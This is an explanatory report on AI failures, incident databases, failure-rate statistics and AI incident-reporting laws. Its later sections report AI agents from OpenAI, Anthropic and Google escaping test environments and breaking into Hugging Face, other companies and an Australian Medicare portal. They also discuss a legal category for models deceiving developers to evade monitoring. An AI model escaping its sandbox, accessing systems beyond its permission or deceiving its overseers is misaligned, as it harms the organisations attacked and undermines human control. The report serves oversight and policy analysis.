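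Whether these count as AI failures depends on whether a failure requires a mistake by the model. The models may have been right about every flaw, so improving their accuracy might change nothing. But without them, the banks would not have had to install so many repairs so quickly. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption was worth accepting, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. A rule requiring banks to test repairs before installing them would address the immediate cause but give attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

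The opposite danger is that investigators establish AI's role too late. On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. American forces were using the software company Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI to help select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 *Newsweek* article, cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

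Both accounts could be true. A targeting system can work exactly as designed and still recommend a school as a target because its information is old. The failure would then lie with the people who supplied the information or approved the strike without checking it, and with the commanders who decided how much time they had to check. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

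Nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. If AI contributed, the same weakness could cause more deaths while the system stays in use, but if it did not, the talk of AI may protect officers who ignored the warnings. Other AI systems have added to the public confusion. According to Atherton's list, Grok and Google's Gemini misidentified a genuine photograph of the victims' graveyard as one of an unrelated disaster. Pan and colleagues want operators of AI agents to log what information a system retrieved, what it did and when people intervened. Such records could show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old its information was and who approved the strike.

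## What can incident databases show?

Individual cases prove that AI systems can fail in certain ways, but a lawmaker would also want to know how often they fail and whether the risk is growing. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and their totals have risen quickly. However, these totals include many incidents that don't involve brittleness, and they don't measure how often AI systems fail relative to how much they are used.

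### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and its editors decide which reports qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The editors record public allegations without trying to settle whether each one is true.

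This definition covers only events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) uses the term "issues" for reports that fail the criteria, such as a warning about a risk that has not yet led to harm. CSET uses a stricter test, which requires that someone suffered harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. According to the AI Incident Database, not all of its entries would pass.

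The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the monitor already includes the event.

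The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet. Before November 2024 its incident monitor used older machine learning methods, and the OECD is still relabelling the entries from that time. Until it finishes, differences between early and recent years may come partly from the change in method.

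The third well-known project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts 1,600 entries from the database by risk, cause and severity. The tracker can therefore show what the database contains but can't serve as an independent check on it.

### A rising total

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual number was below 100 until 2022. These yearly figures can still change because editors keep adding old incidents. The OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. By November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had in July.

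Two sources that both show a steep rise are only weak confirmation of each other if both depend heavily on news reports, as these do. If journalists write more about AI, both totals will probably go up even if AI systems fail no more often. The OECD's live *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* website carries the label "media discourse monitor" and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

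Growing use would also raise the totals. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% increase in incidents would mean about 22% fewer incidents per use. Nobody has a good figure for total use, so the rate of incidents per use could have risen or fallen.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on news reports, and its results are more mixed. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. But among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. AI may have become less reliable at those organisations, or they may have used it more.

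### What the entries are about

Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 entries. Atherton sorted them into ten groups.

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and other influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
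| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Scams, influence operations and sexual images account for 64 entries, or 43%. In most of these, the AI tool did what its user wanted. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping needs a voice generator that works well, so more robust tools might lead to more incidents. People may still want laws against such misuse, but it is not evidence that AI systems fail when conditions change.

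The groups for formal records, physical systems and agents probably contain most of the failures that matter for brittleness. Together they have 48 entries, about a third of the total. This figure is rough because Atherton grouped entries by theme, not cause. The influence group includes a case in which Grok reportedly mistook a genuine video of Israel's prime minister for a deepfake, which is an ordinary model error. But the agents group includes a case in which criminals used AI to attack a company's cloud account. And a Navy drone boat reportedly capsized another boat after someone sent it a command by mistake.

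The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker sorts the whole database by cause. The newest version lists about half of all incidents as intentional. The largest category is malicious actors, followed by a broad category for failures and limitations of AI systems. An older version, the *Risk Classification Overview*, attributed 35% of all incidents and 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of these failures could still have risen, so their falling share does not show that AI systems became more robust. For example, if such failures caused 30 of 90 incidents in one year and 72 of 362 in a later year, their share would have dropped from 33% to 20% even though their number more than doubled.

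These classifications are also less precise than the percentages suggest. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models were best at classifying the cause of an incident, so the finding about intent is probably among the tracker's more dependable results. They were worst at choosing a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, where four of eight models initially agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model did as well as a human reviewer, but the researchers had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents.

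The OECD's labels cover an even wider range. Of ten entries dated November 10, 2026, four were hazards, including Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The other six were incidents, including three frauds and a round of job cuts at the airline Qantas. Only one of the ten, an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website, clearly involved an AI system doing something its operator did not want.

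### How incidents get into a database

Because journalists choose which failures to cover, a database built on news will overrepresent dramatic and strange ones. For example, a robotaxi in a river gets more attention than a hospital alert that never sounded. The sepsis cases that Epic's old model missed in Michigan came to light through a single study, not through news stories about individual patients. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and may underrepresent less accessible regions.

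The number of incidents in the database also depends on how much time its lead editor has and what that person decides to look into. The database's website credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next person on the list.

After seeing reports about AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, for example, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on influence operations concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but it doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of political fakery, because a similar search in another country might have found just as many.

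Delays in adding incidents make short-term trends even harder to read. The database added 109 entries from February to April 2026, according to Atherton's previous roundup, and 148 from May to July, an increase of more than a third. But of the first 122 entries in the later batch, only 41 describe incidents from those three months, and the oldest is dated January 2020.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, could count a failure several times if it leads to a lawsuit, an investigation and a new law. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event. The breach of the Australian website took place in June, but the entry is from November, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response.

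The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore uses the data to study which topics are gaining or losing coverage. This use is reasonable because a count of news events measures media attention fairly directly.

### Disengagements per mile

The AI Incident Database compares its work to the study of accidents in aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A simple count of deaths would show a much smaller improvement, because air traffic has grown greatly over that time. AI incident databases don't record how much AI systems are used, so nobody can adjust their totals in the same way.

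California's self-driving records, in which Waymo's apparent improvement could have been due to chance, also show how much difference exposure can make. Companies had to report their mileage and every disengagement (each time a test car left self-driving mode). Pan and colleagues compared four companies over the two years to November 2019. The miles in the table were calculated from their disengagement counts and rates.

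| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,700,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,280,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% |

Zoox had seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo. Waymo had almost four times as many in total, but its cars drove about 28 times as far. An incident database that counted the two companies' disengagements without recording mileage would have ranked them in the wrong order.

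To estimate whether each company was improving, Pan and colleagues used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of separate events. For each company, it assumes that

expected disengagements in month *t* = miles driven in that month × e^(α + β*t*)

The number α sets the starting rate, and each month the rate is multiplied by e^β. Because the formula includes mileage, a company that doubles its driving should have twice as many disengagements if its cars are no better or worse than before. For Waymo the best estimate of β was −0.021, and e^−0.021 is 0.979, so the rate appeared to fall by 2.1% a month, or about 38% over the whole period.

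The reliability of this estimate depends on how irregular the monthly counts are. In a Poisson model, events occur independently, and the variance of a count equals its average. Waymo had about nine disengagements a month, so under this model its monthly count should typically have differed from the expected number by about three, the square root of nine. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed. This might happen if disengagements come in clusters, for example because a company moves its cars to harder streets for a month or installs a faulty update.

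Pan and colleagues measured overdispersion by taking the difference between the actual and expected count for each month, squaring it and dividing by the expected count. They then added up the results and divided by the number of months, less an allowance for the numbers estimated in fitting the model. The result should be about 1 if events are independent, but it was 2.03 for Waymo.

The standard error of β, which measures its uncertainty, therefore grows by the square root of 2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016. The 95% range for the monthly change runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of 1%. Over the two years, this is compatible with anything from a 70% decline to a 27% increase. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI were large enough to remain clear after the same correction. Zoox's cars had driven too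 little to provide much evidence of either a decline or an increase.

Even this unusually good record has limits. It counts disengagements rather than crashes, and it leaves out dangerous driving when nobody takes over. A company with cautious test drivers may report more disengagements than one that takes more risks. The rates also don't account for differences between routes, so part of the gap between Waymo and Zoox could reflect where they drove. And Cruise's rate was clearly falling in 2019, four years before the company lost its permit after an accident.

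Most AI incident reports contain much less information than this. Pan and colleagues therefore use them only to classify causes, not to estimate failure rates. They note that AI agents would need a different measure of exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool uses. Once companies recorded that measure, the same model would apply.

### What companies report to investors

Companies may know about failures that never reach the press, so their own reports could in principle fill some of the gaps. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether the official filings of US-listed companies mention incidents that are already public. Their copy of the AI Incident Database, from July 27, 2026, had 1,597 entries, 1,389 of them dated 2019 or later. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than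 three-quarters of the matches.

For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months:

- Four incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing with enough detail to identify them.
- For three more, a filing mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation, but didn't clearly describe the incident.
- For 278, the company discussed only general risks related to the technology or the type of harm. In just 84 of these cases did the text match both.
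- For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing relevant.

To check their search, they read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents that had seemed to be missing. They found no disclosures the search had missed.

The companies did not necessarily break the law. US securities rules generally require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no US rule during the period required them to report AI incidents as such. The few incidents they did disclose tended to involve large sums or formal legal action. The property website Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. An AI system can seriously harm one person without noticeably affecting the accounts of a company as large as Alphabet.

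Filings disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and four of the 215 mildest (1.9%), too few to establish whether worse incidents were more likely to be disclosed. The study would probably have missed even a threefold difference in disclosure rates.

The study also can't show how many failures companies keep to themselves, because it began with incidents that were already public. It covers only certain filings, so it would leave out anything a company said about an incident on its website or in a call with investors. But it shows that someone who relied on securities filings would miss nearly all of the incidents in the database, including many that had been in the news.

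### Learning from single cases

Incident databases are most useful for questions that don't depend on how often failures occur. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a failure can't happen. For example, Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. A system like this may handle many small earthquakes correctly before a major one, so a long record of success would be weak evidence that it will work when the major one comes.

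Similar cases can also point to a common cause. On March 22, 2026, a delivery robot from Serve Robotics crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. If glass was the problem both times, the city could require every delivery robot to pass a test with glass walls. The city would not need to know how many miles the robots had driven or how often they hit things.

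The databases are less reliable about causes when the only evidence is a news report. Journalists rarely have access to a system's internal records, and the first explanation may be wrong. A lack of entries is also weak evidence that a product is safe, since few people may use it or its failures may be hard to notice.

Advocates of early regulation can use these records to support the claim that AI systems fail in ways their tests did not reveal. The records can't show whether a typical AI system is becoming more dangerous, or whether its failures cost more than a rule would. To judge either, regulators would need a record of both failures and exposure, as California had for its test cars. Pan and colleagues know of no such record for AI agents in everyday use.

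## What do current laws require on robustness and failure reporting?

Incident databases contain what journalists and volunteers happen to notice. Governments can instead require companies to report their failures, but in July 2025 only China and the European Union did so for general-purpose AI models such as GPT or Claude, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers, and it is doubtful that any of these laws required a report in most of those cases.

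### Accuracy and robustness in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in areas such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifetime. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must:

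- state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups or a fail-safe plan;
- limit the risk that a system which keeps learning after its release will train on its own biased outputs;
- protect it against attacks, including corrupted training data and adversarial inputs.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could worsen the system's performance, which partly defines its operating envelope.

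These requirements fit the known weaknesses of AI systems quite well, but they contain no numbers. Whether an image classifier that loses nearly half its accuracy under attack is "appropriate" depends on its purpose and on what other systems can do. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which shows that the lawmakers knew measurement was a problem.

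### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards to make such general requirements precise. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and authorities presume a company that follows them complies with the law. A standard for Article 15 might specify which changes in conditions to test and how to report the results. Without one, a company can still design its own tests but can't be sure a regulator will accept them.

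The standards were late, and on July 24, 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU published an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm Cooley puts these delays at 16 and 12 months.

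The regulation cites missing standards and guidance as a reason for the delay. It says that keeping the original date would have jeopardised the rules and could have greatly increased the cost of complying with them. The law was waiting for measurement only in part, because the regulation also cites EU countries' lateness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, which had nothing to do with science. It does not claim that robustness has proved impossible to measure.

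From December 2, 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers set this ban without waiting for a standard. It can also apply to an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the chance of such images, even when people try to get around them in foreseeable ways. This in effect requires robustness against deliberate attack. The regulation doesn't specify how much reduction is enough, so enforcement may still run into the measurement problem.

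The postponement will also affect some systems long after 2028. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But a system can become less accurate without any change in its design, and a provider that redesigns an old system to make it more robust might have to comply with all the new rules.

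### The EU's reporting duties

The AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article as requiring them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

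Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days for the most severe or widespread cases. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

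Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus did not list Article 73 itself among the rules it postponed.

Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes and describes as vague. An AI system's failure counts only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

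- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission's draft guidance suggests that the failure can be ordinary. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists wrong classifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among the examples. But a company would have to report such a failure only if it caused serious harm, and the link between the failure and the harm can be hard to see. For example, nobody may connect a patient's death with a sepsis alert that never sounded, so the provider could unknowingly fail to report it.

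### State laws in the US

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken into another organisation's computers (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The main reporting duties come from state laws.

California was first, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

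SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
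- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three apply only after someone has suffered harm. The fourth can cover a near miss, but only if the model deceived its own developer. An agent that hacks a company without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone would normally fall outside all four.

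SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It has no equivalent of Article 15, so it doesn't set a level of robustness that their models must reach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but considered it not specific enough, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law lets the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules and enforce them. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, sets the same 72-hour limit. According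 to Fischer and Presta, both laws define an incident in essentially the same way as California's does.

New York's 72-hour limit for reporting a critical safety incident may be less strict than it sounds. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the state applies the law that way, a company could investigate for a month before reaching that conclusion and still report on time. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which seems to leave less room for a long investigation.

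### Federal orders and a voluntary accord

Automated vehicle crashes are an exception to the lack of federal reporting rules. Since 2021, an order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The previous version allowed one day for the first report. Companies generally report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

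The table compares the deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or less for a death or the most severe cases | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
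| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| NHTSA crash order | 5 days, or monthly for less serious crashes | 2021, with current deadlines from June 2025 |

Two other federal measures from 2026 concern access and safeguards rather than failure reporting. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October analysis in *Lawfare*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *The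 Information*. Government testers may therefore learn about weaknesses before a model's release, but outsiders can't tell what the testers look for or find.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta count the accord as self-governance and write that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. The accord doesn't create a reporting duty like those in the state laws, though a company that broke its promise might suffer politically.

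### The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Neither company had instructed its models to attack these organisations.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, published a technical report and allowed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Anthropic published its own report. Both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office considered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

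OpenAI did not formally report every incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI also filed no report after its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

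Google took nearly two months to publicly disclose a similar incident, in which its Gemini model hacked three companies during another lab's test. It did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### The dispute over "serious incident"

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report even the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta note that the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report this attack, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

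Whether an AI agent's break-in counts as serious could depend on what the agent finds. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a hack that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify, while one that reached only public software might not. But the developer would have lost control of its agent in both cases. A regulator that wants early warning needs to hear about harmless break-ins too, because later ones may cause harm.

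Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product's release. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials, so it doesn't clearly describe an agent that escapes by accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a different argument from a Bloomberg report, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the law extends that far.

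The AI Office could ask companies questions without first settling these disputes. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that it had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Commission spokesperson who said the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Since the Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, the duty to report had probably not given it a full picture.

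Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as part of an investigation. In early December, however, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

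The US state laws would have made little difference. Fischer and Presta find that no escape so far has clearly met the laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Prosecutors would also struggle to use the main US computer crime law, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. If nobody at the company wanted the agent to break in, it is unclear whose intention would count.

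### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

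| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |

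OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe it had either, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner, explaining that it had wanted to finish investigating first. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all, and cites a TechCrunch article on an Australian investigation into whether OpenAI broke the law.

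Australia has no dedicated AI safety law yet, but the government plans to introduce one in 2027. The breach would probably not have counted as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California, since it apparently caused no injury, major damage or loss of personal data.

Even if those laws had covered the breach, their deadlines would have shortened the delay only moderately. Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12. A 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27, two weeks before the email and 69 days after the breach. A 72-hour limit would have required one by August 15, still 57 days after the breach. About two-thirds of the delay before the email came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done. To shorten that part, a law would need to require companies to monitor their agents during tests, with a person or automated system ready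 to raise an alarm. The government would also have needed a better way to receive the warning than an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### What crash reports show that AI reports do not

Crash reporting rules are in some ways more useful than the new AI laws, but they also have gaps. The table shows whether each rule requires the information a regulator would need to estimate risks and find their causes.

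| Rule | Exposure | Near misses | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash order | No | No | NHTSA can investigate |
| California SB 53 | No | Only some cases of deception | The state reviews reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | No | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | National authorities can investigate |

A company can usually recognise a car crash without debating legal definitions. The reporting threshold is also much lower than in the AI laws. An airbag deployment is enough, even if nobody is hurt, while California's law mostly requires a death or injury and the EU's requires serious harm. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so outside researchers can study them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will instead issue anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher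 Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. This protects companies' secrets and may make them more willing to report, but others will find it harder to learn from a particular failure.

Crash reports alone would not have revealed many of Waymo's problems. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn without hitting anything, so the crash order would not have required a report. Regulators have the details because a separate US rule requires vehicle manufacturers to report a safety defect once they conclude that it exists, even if no one has been hurt. A similar rule for AI agents might have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, since in both cases the developer found out that its safeguards had failed.

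For high-risk systems, Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider that learns its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights to investigate and inform the authorities. But the Omnibus postponed this requirement, which would not cover a general-purpose model in a developer's internal tests anyway.

Independent investigation of AI incidents still depends heavily on the companies. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let it. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board, which neither makes nor regulates cars, can investigate a serious car crash even if the manufacturer doesn't want it to. No similar body exists for AI agents. The AI Office can demand documents, but three research and advocacy groups warned in a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding EU duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged the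 EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

None of these rules requires companies to report exposure, such as miles driven. Researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because its mileage is available from other sources. Article 72 of the EU AI Act could eventually help, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform in use. But the Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory template with a voluntary one, so companies' figures may be hard to compare. The Commission must publish guidance that includes the voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

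Developers of AI agents probably already have much of the data. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If such a review found 20 break-ins in 2 billion runs, the rate would be one in 100 million. A regulator could then check whether the rate fell after the company improved its safeguards. It could also estimate that a company with 10 billion runs a year would have about 100 break-ins unless the rate changed.

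## Can a technology be regulated before science can explain it?

Regulators receive failure reports after something has gone wrong. To prevent a failure, they would have to judge beforehand whether a system is safe enough to use. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that test results cannot yet support this judgement for deep learning. But governments have regulated other technologies that scientists only partly understood, including steamboats and drugs, and some of those rules seem to have saved many lives.

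### The argument from causal theory

The argument has four steps:

1. A regulator can test a product in only a few situations and has to infer how it will behave in all the others.
2. This inference needs a theory of what makes the product succeed or fail, such as the mechanics behind car crash tests.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning. A network's output depends on billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of an input will affect it.
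4. A regulator therefore can't tell whether a benchmark covers the situations that matter, and a good score guarantees nothing about later use.

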